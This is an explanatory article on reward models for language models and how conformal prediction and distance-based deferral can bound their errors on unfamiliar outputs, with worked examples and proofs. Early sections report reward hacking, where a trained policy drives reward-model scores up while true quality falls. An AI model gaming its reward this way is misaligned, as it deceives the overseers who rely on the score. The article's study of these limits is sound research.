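# Conformal prediction and distance-based deferral for reward models scoring out-of-distribution outputs

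## What do reward models score, and what would a guarantee on a score promise?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train reward models on judgements by people or another AI system, then use them in place of those judges because people cannot grade every response a language model writes during its training. The scores are least reliable on out-of-distribution outputs, which are responses drawn from a different distribution than the reward model's training data.

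Researchers have proposed two remedies. Conformal prediction adds to each score a set or interval that contains the right answer at a stated rate. Distance-based deferral withholds the score when an output is far from the training data and sends the output to a human or a judge (a language model prompted to rate responses, usually slower and more expensive than a reward model). Both can come with guarantees, which are easy to misread.

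### Learning a score from comparisons

Most training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that an annotator liked better. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

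Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that A wins is σ(1), about 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large.

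The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would produce the same probability and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, raises this as a practical nuisance.

### Two uses, and the drift they cause

Developers use the trained reward model in two ways. In best-of-n, they sample n responses from a language model for the same prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model (here called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

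Reinforcement learning almost inevitably makes the policy's responses unlike the reward model's training data. Annotators typically compared responses from the initial policy, and every update moves the policy further from it while the reward model stays fixed. For this reason, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the resulting failures as a problem of distribution shift. The drift can be large. In one training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), 94% of the policy's outputs at its best checkpoint began with the same line. The study's reference judge still rated those outputs highly, so sameness alone does not prove that they were bad. But no ordinary reward model has trained on preference pairs in which nearly every response opens identically.

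Best-of-n changes the distribution less, because the policy stays fixed. But it keeps the response with the highest score, so it is more likely to keep responses that the reward model scores too high than ones it scores too low.

Researchers call it reward hacking when the score goes up but quality does not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an early example from Atari games. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

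Language models show the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a reward based on grading rubrics, and tracked a separate "gold" score as the measure of true quality. Both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training reward kept climbing to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at its peak.

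Drift does not always end this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy on the scores of a calibrated judge that had seen none of the policy's answers during calibration. Over all 100 steps and 25,600 sampled answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. However, the labels came from an answer key, which open-ended preferences don't have.

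### What the score leaves out

A reward model could give the same score of 2.1 to a response that resembles thousands in its training data and to one in a language that the annotators never saw, and we couldn't tell them apart from the score alone.

The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two scores into a probability, which makes the gap seem more informative than either score alone. But a probability near one half can mean either that annotators are split or that the reward model had too little data to tell. A large gap can also be unreliable. Leike and colleagues pointed out that the neural networks typical of 2018 extrapolate linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward for an extreme input tends towards plus or minus infinity. Such a network can become more confident as inputs become less familiar.

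A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, among the pairs where it gives the favoured response an 80% chance of being better, that response should be better 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between accuracy and calibration across the reward models on RewardBench 2, a public leaderboard.

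LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of both under distribution shift in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one reward model of the time, built on the DeBERTa language model, on English text summaries that people had compared in pairs. They then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

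| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did much more harm than unfamiliar prompts, which is bad news for anyone training a policy, since the responses are what training changes. (Some of the drop may belong to the translation software, which can blur the very difference that the annotators had noticed.)

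In a further test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses at increasing rates. As the responses became stranger, accuracy fell before confidence did. The reward model was overconfident on mildly odd responses and well calibrated on near-gibberish, although LeVine and colleagues doubt that the original labels still apply to gibberish. A policy under training presumably writes fluent but mildly odd text, the kind on which the reward model was most overconfident.

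That was one small model on one task in 2023, but larger and newer reward models still lose accuracy when the data change. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences over assistant responses. The model picked the preferred response in 79.3% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, 73.5% of UltraFeedback pairs, and 61.0% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Guessing would give 50% on each.

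Part of that fall is due to a harder test. The same model trained on Anthropic's own data reached only 72.6% on that test, so roughly 7 of the 18 lost points come from the dataset's difficulty and 12 from the failure to transfer. The experiment cannot show which difference between the datasets caused that failure. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data, and the annotation rules also differ.

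A reward model can do well on familiar data and still do much worse when the data changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary reward models with "implicit" ones, which derive the reward from the probabilities that a fine-tuned language model assigns to a response. On mathematics problems like those in training, the two kinds scored 97.1% and 97.2% respectively. On a benchmark whose responses were worded differently from those in training, the ordinary reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%.

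Recent evidence on calibration is mixed. *RewardUQ* trained reward models on three preference datasets and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. The expected calibration error mostly stayed below 10%, which is reassuring, but the study had first screened its settings for good calibration on validation data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. These models overestimated that chance, and by more when a weaker language model had written the solution or the problems were harder.

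### A set around the score

Conformal prediction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a margin of error based on its past mistakes. The developer sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. For each example, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits the reward model's prediction, and then finds the level that, say, 90% of these scores stay below. For a new output, the method returns a prediction set containing every label whose score would stay below that level. This set might be the interval from 3.1 to 4.6 if the labels are ratings on a five-point scale, or A alone, B alone, or both if they are choices between A and B. A poor reward model gets wide sets, but they still contain the true label at the chosen rate, provided that the calibration examples and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly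 means that their order carries no information.

### Deferral of unfamiliar outputs

A deferral rule decides for each output whether to use the reward model. A distance-based rule measures how far the output is from the training data, commonly using a neural network's internal representation of the text. Outputs whose distance is below a threshold keep their scores, and the rest go to a human or a judge. The acceptance rate is the share of outputs that keep their scores. A stricter threshold lowers this rate and increases spending on human labour.

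For reward models, the idea goes back at least to Leike and colleagues. They wanted reward models to be accurate in situations an agent had never visited, but saw no clear principled way to achieve this. As one stopgap, they suggested detecting out-of-distribution inputs so that a system could hand those cases to a human operator. They did not test the suggestion, and they warned that handling unfamiliar inputs reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide in 2018.

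### Three promises

Saying a reward model is "right 90% of the time" can mean at least three things, which a hypothetical example can help distinguish. A reward model compares the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs, and conformal prediction returns a set for each pair, with a target coverage rate of 90%. Of these pairs, 900 resemble the calibration data and 100 do not.

| | Pairs | Set holds both A and B | One label, correct | One label, wrong | Sets containing the true label |
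|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 500 | 340 | 60 | 93.3% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 90% |

*Marginal coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true label, averaged over all inputs and calibration sets. Standard conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, and in the example it is 90%, as it should be. The 500 sets that contain both labels count as successes, though they don't show which response is better.

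*Conditional coverage* is the same probability for one given input, or for one group of inputs. In the example it is 60% for the unfamiliar pairs, but the surplus among the familiar pairs hides this shortfall in the overall figure. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast that assigns a 30% chance of rain to two kinds of day, when it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The forecast looks calibrated when the days are pooled, but it is too high for the first kind and too low for the second. Someone who asks whether to trust the score of a particular response is asking about conditional coverage.

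*Accuracy on accepted outputs* is the share of correct verdicts among those not deferred. Suppose the developer keeps the 500 verdicts with a single label and sends the other 500 pairs to a human. The reward model is right on 400 of the 500 it keeps, or 80%, although the sets had 90% marginal coverage. All 100 errors are among the accepted pairs, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one. If a distance rule also deferred the 100 unfamiliar pairs, accuracy on the remaining 400 would rise to 85%, still below the 90% coverage.

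Developers often measure and report a reward model's accuracy on only the pairs whose scores differ by more than some threshold. *WildReward* (2026), for instance, kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of the total, and its reward model was right on 87% of them. That figure describes one benchmark, while a guarantee would have to cover pairs that nobody has labelled yet and would need its own conditions.

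*Pause and Reflect* (2026) shows how much the conditions matter in a related problem, deciding whether a language model should answer a reasoning question or abstain. When a conformal rule was calibrated on an easier dataset and applied to a harder one, two of the models made errors at several times the target rate. A third, about equally accurate on both datasets, stayed close to the target. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the harder dataset brought the errors back under control in every case, but the models answered fewer questions.

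## How does conformal prediction guarantee coverage?

Conformal prediction with a separate calibration set, as sketched earlier, is called split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) also describes full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both training and calibration but retrains the model for every candidate label of every new input. This retraining is infeasible for a reward model the size of a language model.

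### The steps, with 19 calibration examples

Suppose a reward model predicts the average rating, from 1 to 5, that several annotators would give a response. This average need not be a whole number. The developer chooses an error rate α, here 0.1 for a target coverage of 90%, and then does the following.

1. Train the reward model *f* on the training set and freeze it.
2. For each of the *n* calibration examples, compute a nonconformity score. The simplest choice is the absolute error, $S_i = |Y_i - f(X_i)|$, where $X_i$ is the prompt with its response and $Y_i$ is the human rating.
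3. Sort these errors and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold *q*, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new output *X*, return every rating *y* with $|y - f(X)| \le q$. This is the interval from $f(X) - q$ to $f(X) + q$.

Suppose the 19 calibration errors, from smallest to largest, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.29, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.50, 0.56, 0.61, 0.68, 0.75 and 1.40. Then *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 0.75. If the reward model gives a new response a score of 3.85, the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.6.

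The *n* + 1 matters for small calibration sets. With 10 examples and a 90% coverage target, the formula gives ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the developer has to use the largest error as the threshold. The 9th smallest error would be too low. Although 9 of the 10 calibration errors are no larger than it, the error on the new output is an eleventh draw and lands at or below it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time.

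With 9 examples, the formula again picks the largest error. With 8, it gives ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth error, so the method sets *q* to infinity and returns every possible rating. Even the largest of the 8 errors is too low a threshold, because a new error exceeds it one time in nine, or 11% of the time, and the developer allowed only 10%. In general, a bounded interval requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

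### The proof

The guarantee rests on exchangeability. Write $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ for the calibration examples and $Z_{n+1}$ for the new output with its (still unknown) rating. They are exchangeable if

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma,$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, even though they depend on each other: taking out one highly rated response leaves fewer for the later draws. A developer who shuffles a pool of rated responses and then splits it into calibration and test examples therefore gets exchangeability for free. A developer who calibrates on one policy's responses and then scores another's does not.

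Let $S_{n+1}$ be the reward model's error on the new output. We cannot compute it yet, but the proof uses only its rank. Assume for now that no two errors are equal.

1. The interval contains the true rating exactly when $S_{n+1} \le q$, by the way step 4 builds it.
2. This happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 errors. In the example, a new error of 0.70 would come 18th out of 20, and the interval would contain the rating. An error of 0.80 would come 19th, and it would not.
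3. $S_{n+1}$ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. *This is the one line that uses exchangeability.*
4. So the probability of coverage is $k/(n+1)$. Since *k* is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, this is at least $1-\alpha$.

With 19 calibration examples, coverage is 18/20, or exactly 90%. Rounding up can raise coverage above the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1). Tied scores can raise it further but cannot lower it.

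Line 3 depends on the separate training set. Because the developer froze the reward model before calibration, every error comes from applying the same fixed function to an example, so exchangeable examples give exchangeable errors. Errors on the training data can't be used for calibration because the reward model has already fitted those ratings, which makes its errors on them too small. A subtler mistake, given as an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to keep whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set and then calibrate on that same set. This breaks the guarantee even if the data are exchangeable. Developers who compare many reward-model checkpoints need a further set of labels for choosing among them.

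The procedure is also a hypothesis test in disguise. For each candidate rating *y*, the developer can ask how surprising it would be, given the calibration errors, if *y* were the true rating:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge |y - f(X)|\}}{n+1}$$

The prediction set consists of the ratings with $p(y) > \alpha$. In the example, a rating 0.7 away from the prediction has a p-value of 3/20 because two calibration errors are at least that large, so it is in the set. A rating 1.0 away has a p-value of 2/20 and is excluded.

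### A bad reward model pays in width

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. Suppose a model predicts 3 for every response, and human ratings are spread evenly between 1 and 5. Its absolute errors are then spread evenly between 0 and 2. With a large calibration set, the threshold for 90% coverage is about 1.8, so every response gets an interval from about 1.2 to 4.8, which contains about 90% of human ratings.

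The interval is also useless, because it is the same for every response and covers nine tenths of the scale. It excludes ratings below 1.2 and above 4.8, so it never covers an outstanding response. This is a problem for best-of-n, which is meant to find outstanding responses.

A better reward model makes smaller errors, so its intervals are narrower. But if the nonconformity score is the absolute error, all the intervals have the same width, so an arithmetic answer on which every annotator agrees gets the same 1.5-point margin as a poem on which they disagree.

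### Conformalized quantile regression

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the width of the predicted range vary with the input. The method starts from a model that predicts a low and a high quantile of the label for each input. For 90% coverage, these are usually the 5% and 95% quantiles. If the predictions were perfect, 5% of an input's ratings would fall below the range and 5% above it.

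Training a model to predict a quantile takes only a change of loss function. For the quantile at level τ, the "pinball loss" is

$$\rho_\tau(y, \hat y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - \hat y) & \text{if } y > \hat y \\ (1-\tau)\,(\hat y - y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.95, a prediction one point too low adds 0.95 to the loss, and a prediction one point too high adds 0.05. Raising the prediction lowers the average loss until only 5% of the labels lie above it, so the average loss is smallest at the 95% quantile.

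The predicted quantiles carry no guarantee of their own, and this is where the conformal step comes in. For each calibration example, the nonconformity score is the signed distance from the label to the predicted range:

$$S_i = \max\{\hat q_{\text{low}}(X_i) - Y_i,\ Y_i - \hat q_{\text{high}}(X_i)\}$$

The score is positive if the rating falls outside the range and negative if it falls inside. The developer takes the *k*-th smallest score as *q*, as before, and moves both ends of every range outwards by *q*. If *q* is 0.1, an arithmetic answer with a predicted range of 4.0 to 4.4 gets the interval from 3.9 to 4.5, and a poem with a predicted range of 2.2 to 4.5 gets 2.1 to 4.6. If the predicted ranges were too wide, *q* is negative and the intervals shrink. The same proof applies, since only the nonconformity score has changed.

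Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 standard regression datasets, with 20 random splits of each and a target of 90%. They rescaled the labels so that widths would be comparable. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, linear (ridge) regression | 3.06 | 90.03% |
| Conformal, neural network | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Conformal, neural network, errors scaled by predicted difficulty | 1.81 | 89.95% |
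| Conformalized quantile regression, neural network | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| Quantile neural network, no conformal step | 1.49 | 88.51% |

All four conformal methods reach their target coverage, but the worst produces intervals more than twice as wide as the best. The last row, for quantile networks without the conformal step, looks nearly as good, but Romano and colleagues warn that such networks are volatile. They cite earlier experiments where the nominal level was 95% but actual coverage fell well below 50% for some training settings.

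The third row is an older way to vary the width. It divides each error by a second model's estimate of the error's likely size. The second model learns from the first model's errors on the training data, but a large neural network may make almost none there, so the second model would learn little about which inputs are hard. This seems a serious drawback for reward models, which are large neural networks.

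Romano and colleagues also give a version that controls the two ends separately, so that the label falls below the interval at most 5% of the time and above it at most 5% of the time. Its intervals were somewhat wider (1.58 against 1.40 for the neural network). The extra width could be worthwhile for a reward model, since a policy in training will find responses that the reward model overrates, not ones that it underrates.

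Some reward models already predict quantiles. *Know What You Don't Know* replaced the last layer of process reward models with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, for example 10%, 50% and 90%, and trained it with a pinball loss. It made the labels by sampling many continuations of each partial solution and counting how many reached the right answer. A developer could conformalize these quantiles, but a calibration set with dozens of partial solutions per question would not be exchangeable with a partial solution to a new question, because partial solutions to the same question resemble each other more. Using one partial solution per question would fix that but make the calibration set much smaller.

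### What the average hides

Conformalized quantile regression makes the intervals more sensible, but its guarantee is still marginal. Coverage holds on average across inputs, so all the errors may fall on one kind of input or one class of labels. In a comment under Jessica's blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, Anastasios Angelopoulos wrote that "the surgeon general's warning should be bigger" about this limitation.

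If legal advice makes up 5% of the responses and has coverage of only 40%, against 92.6% for everything else, overall coverage is still 90%. But a lawyer who used the model only for legal advice would get prediction sets that miss the true score 60% of the time.

Coverage for one kind of response can fall well below the overall 90%. Misses make up 10% of all outputs, so a kind of response that makes up a share δ of all outputs can have a miss rate of at most 0.1/δ. If it makes up a fifth of outputs, its coverage is at least 50%. If it makes up less than a tenth, its coverage can be zero. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

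A developer who knows which kinds of response to worry about can calibrate each group separately. With 1,000 calibration examples, about 50 would be legal advice, and the threshold for legal advice would be the 46th smallest of those 50 errors. By the same proof, coverage is then at least 90% within each group. The groups can also depend on the label, for instance one for each band of ratings, which would stop the constant reward model from missing every outstanding response. But each group needs at least 9 calibration examples of its own. The developer also has to fix the groups before looking at the calibration data, and cannot set up a group for a trick that the policy has not learned yet.

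### Why conditional coverage is impossible

Ideally the guarantee would hold for each output separately, with no groups to choose. Barber and colleagues credit the proof that this is impossible to work by Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014. In the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, it concerns any procedure, conformal or not, that turns *n* labelled examples into a prediction set $C(x)$ for each input *x*. Suppose that for *every* distribution of the data, with all examples drawn independently from it,

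$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1}\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Then for any distribution in which no single input has positive probability,

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every label } y.$$

So every label, however implausible, is in the set at least 90% of the time. If labels can be any real number, the set has infinite length at least 90% of the time. If they are ratings from 1 to 5, its average length is at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, which is no better than with the reward model that predicts 3 for everything.

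To prove this, we alter the true distribution slightly. For any input *x* and any label *y*, we let each draw be (*x*, *y*) with a tiny probability ε, and an ordinary example otherwise. Under the altered distribution, *x* always has the label *y*, so $C(x)$ must contain *y* at least 90% of the time. But *n* examples from the altered distribution are indistinguishable from *n* examples from the true one, except with probability at most *n*ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, $C(x)$ must also contain *y* at least 90% of the time under the true distribution. For reward models, this means no calibration set can rule out that people would hate a particular response that is not in the set.

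The condition on inputs does not strictly hold for text, because there are only countably many strings and a language model gives many of them a positive probability. The argument still holds approximately whenever the calibration set is very unlikely to contain the response in question, which is true of almost any response longer than a few words.

A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs, without naming the groups. A developer can achieve this by brute force, running the ordinary method with an error rate of αδ. For α = 0.1 and groups of at least 5%, that means 99.5% coverage overall, which requires at least 199 calibration examples and usually produces very wide intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can achieve an essentially smaller average width than this kind of brute force.

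Conformal prediction can get closer to conditional coverage for groups of a restricted kind, such as all inputs within some distance of a given point. Otherwise, getting closer requires assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that approximately guarantees conditional coverage if the nonconformity scores follow a mixture distribution. It is unknown whether a reward model's errors do.

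### The luck of the calibration set

The 90% coverage is also an average over calibration sets. A developer usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for perhaps millions of outputs, so if that calibration set happens to produce a threshold that is too high or too low, it affects all of them.

If the examples are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability is not enough here) and there are no ties, the coverage that a calibration set produces follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. With *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.1, *k* is 901 and the distribution is Beta(901, 100). Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88% and 92%, and almost half give slightly less than 90%.

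With the 19 examples from earlier, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About one in twelve such calibration sets gives coverage below 80%. The 90% guarantee still holds because it is an average over calibration sets, but a developer with only one set may get much lower coverage.

A developer who wants to be fairly sure of at least 90% coverage can choose a slightly higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, using the 917th smallest error instead of the 901st reduces the chance that coverage falls below 90% to less than 5%.

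## What does a prediction set for a preference cover?

The coverage guarantee applies to the label *Y*, which is whatever the builders of the calibration set recorded. If three contractors rated each response and the developer stored their average, a 90% interval contains the average of three contractors' ratings 90% of the time. The guarantee does not cover a particular user's opinion or the quality of the response.

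For a reward model, the recorded label can be a rating or the winner of a pair. But the developer often wants the reward that the Bradley–Terry model assumes is behind each choice, which nobody records.

### A rating

The width of a valid interval depends on whether the label is a single rating or an average of several. Suppose individual ratings of a response are normally distributed around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model predicts that average perfectly. The average of four ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a 90% interval for it extends 0.82 points on either side of the prediction. A single rating falls inside that interval only 59% of the time. To cover single ratings 90% of the time, the interval has to extend 1.64 points on either side, which is most of a five-point scale.

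Raters also disagree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person had given to similar prompts and responses, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these comparisons in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale, and on about a third in another dataset, PluriHarms. Some of the gaps may be reasonable, since the responses were similar but not identical. Whatever the cause, an interval calibrated on such ratings has to be wide enough to cover this variation.

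Peer review has the same problem, because reviewers give the same paper different scores. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) built prediction sets for review scores so that authors could see a plausible range before submitting. They note that standard conformal prediction assumes one true label per input, and they urge dataset builders to collect several labels per input.

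### The winner of a pair

A pair has two labels, so only four prediction sets exist: the empty set, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Let the nonconformity score be one minus the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded winner, and let *q* be the threshold from calibration. If *q* is at least 0.5, no set is empty, because one response always has a probability of at least 0.5. If *q* is below 0.5, no set contains both responses, and pairs with probabilities too close to 0.5 get the empty set, which never contains the recorded winner.

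For 90% coverage, *q* falls below 0.5 only if the model picks the recorded winner in about 90% of the calibration pairs. The HelpSteer3 model that Le and colleagues trained picked the winner 79.3% of the time on familiar data. With accuracy that low, the prediction set is never empty and is often {A, B}.

A better model would help, but only up to a point. Imagine a perfect one, which knows exactly how raters would split on every pair. They split 95/5 on 60% of pairs and 60/40 on the rest, and the recorded label is one random rater's choice. If the model always names the favourite, it matches the label with probability

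$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.81.$$

That is 9 points short of 90%. Changing a set from {A} to {A, B} on a 60/40 pair adds 0.4 of a covered pair on average, so the model has to do this on at least 0.09/0.4 = 22.5% of all pairs, which is more than half of the contested ones.

The ordinary conformal procedure returns {A, B} more often than the 22.5% minimum. It treats all pairs with the same split alike, so it returns {A, B} on every contested pair, or 40% of the total, and coverage overshoots to 97%. Reaching the minimum would require breaking ties at random.

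Disagreement among raters therefore widens prediction sets even when the model makes no errors of its own. How much it widens them depends on how the developer turns the raters' choices into a label:

| Recorded label | How often the perfect model names it | Smallest share of {A, B} for 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater's choice | 81% | 22.5% |
| Majority of three raters | 85.5% | 12.8% |
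| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 0% |

The sets in the last row contain a random rater's choice only 81% of the time, even though that row looks best. The raters still disagree, but the labels no longer show it after the vote.

Splits like these are common. *HelpSteer2*, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 24% of them, after leaving out pairs where every annotator's preference was slight or absent.

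The same person can also judge the same pair differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Moving to "about the same" counted as a change. Ten people is a small sample, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

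Like a probability near one half, a set of {A, B} can come from disagreement among raters or from a lack of data. The difference matters for deferral because a human may easily settle a pair that only the model finds hard, but if raters split 60/40 on a pair, asking another person only adds one more sample from that split. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) separate the two sources of uncertainty for this reason in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, and expect a strong judge to help mainly where the reward model lacks data.

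### Calibrating on several labels

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured how coverage changes when expert disagreement is reduced to a single label, as it is in voting. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, and the data included 419 conditions and 1,949 test cases. Stutz and colleagues reduced each case to its most plausible condition and calibrated for 73% coverage of that label. Coverage was only 62% when measured against all the dermatologists' diagnoses, weighted by plausibility.

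Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, keeps the disagreement in the calibration set:

1. Turn the annotations for each calibration input into a distribution over labels. If three of five raters chose A, this is 60% A and 40% B.
2. Draw *m* labels from that distribution for each of the *n* inputs.
3. Pool all *m* × *n* nonconformity scores and take the threshold from the pool, with a small correction to the rank.

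In the skin study, with *m* = 10, this brought coverage up to the 73% target. Covering what the dermatologists actually thought required larger sets, and the average size grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

With one label drawn per input (*m* = 1), the method is ordinary conformal prediction on a random annotator's label, and coverage is at least 1 − α. Drawing more labels reduces the random variation in the threshold, but it puts several copies of each input into the calibration set, and these copies are not exchangeable with a single new input. The guaranteed coverage drops to 1 − 2α, or 80% when α is 0.1. The factor of 2 arises because each round of draws gives a valid p-value, but the average of dependent p-values is guaranteed to be valid only after it is doubled.

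Stutz and colleagues observed coverage close to 1 − α anyway. They also give a version that uses a second calibration split to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-values. This restores the guarantee almost completely if the examples are independent draws.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, get back to 1 − α by another route. An e-value is a nonnegative random quantity whose average is at most 1. Theirs divides the new example's nonconformity score by the mean score of all *n* + 1 examples:

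$$E = \frac{(n+1)\,S_{\text{new}}}{S_1 + \dots + S_n + S_{\text{new}}}$$

By Markov's inequality, *E* reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the set can leave out every label with *E* ≥ 1/α. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so using several annotators does not weaken the guarantee.

The drawback of the e-value sets is their size. On 857 photographs that people had labelled inconsistently, with a coverage target of 70%, the e-value sets had about 90% coverage and were noticeably larger than the Monte Carlo sets, which had about 70%. For preference pairs the method can be useless. At α = 0.1 it excludes a label only if the label's score is at least ten times the average. In the example with the perfect model, no label scores that high, whether the score is one minus the label's probability or the negative logarithm of that probability (which Gauthier and colleagues use),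 so every pair would get {A, B}.

All of these guarantees are relative to the annotators who supplied the labels. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) reports that sets come out too narrow when the annotations understate the real ambiguity, and says its own average of 4.7 annotations per image may be too low. Small panels can hide disagreement. If annotators split 60/40 on a pair, three raters chosen at random will be unanimous 28% of the time. But one of those three picked at random is still a random rater, so a small panel alone does not invalidate average coverage of individual choices. Unrepresentative raters do, as does any later change of raters or guidelines.

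### The reward that nobody observes

A policy should learn how much better A is than B. One rater's choice is weak evidence of that, so a prediction set that covers the choice is not quite what a developer needs for training. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a forest that may be at high risk of wildfire even though it had no fire this year. Similarly, a rater may have chosen B even though most raters would choose A.

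Conformal prediction calibrates on errors, which can only be measured against true values. The true value of a hidden quantity is unavailable, even in the calibration set. Zheng and colleagues note that a valid set for such a quantity is impossible in general unless we assume more structure. They assume a known "forward model", which gives the probability of each observable outcome for any value of the hidden quantity. The Bradley–Terry model is a forward model because it converts a difference in rewards into a probability of winning.

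Preference data constrain only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt, so they leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward of response *y* to prompt *x*, then *r*(*x*, *y*) + *s*(*x*) fits the data equally well for any function *s* of the prompt alone.

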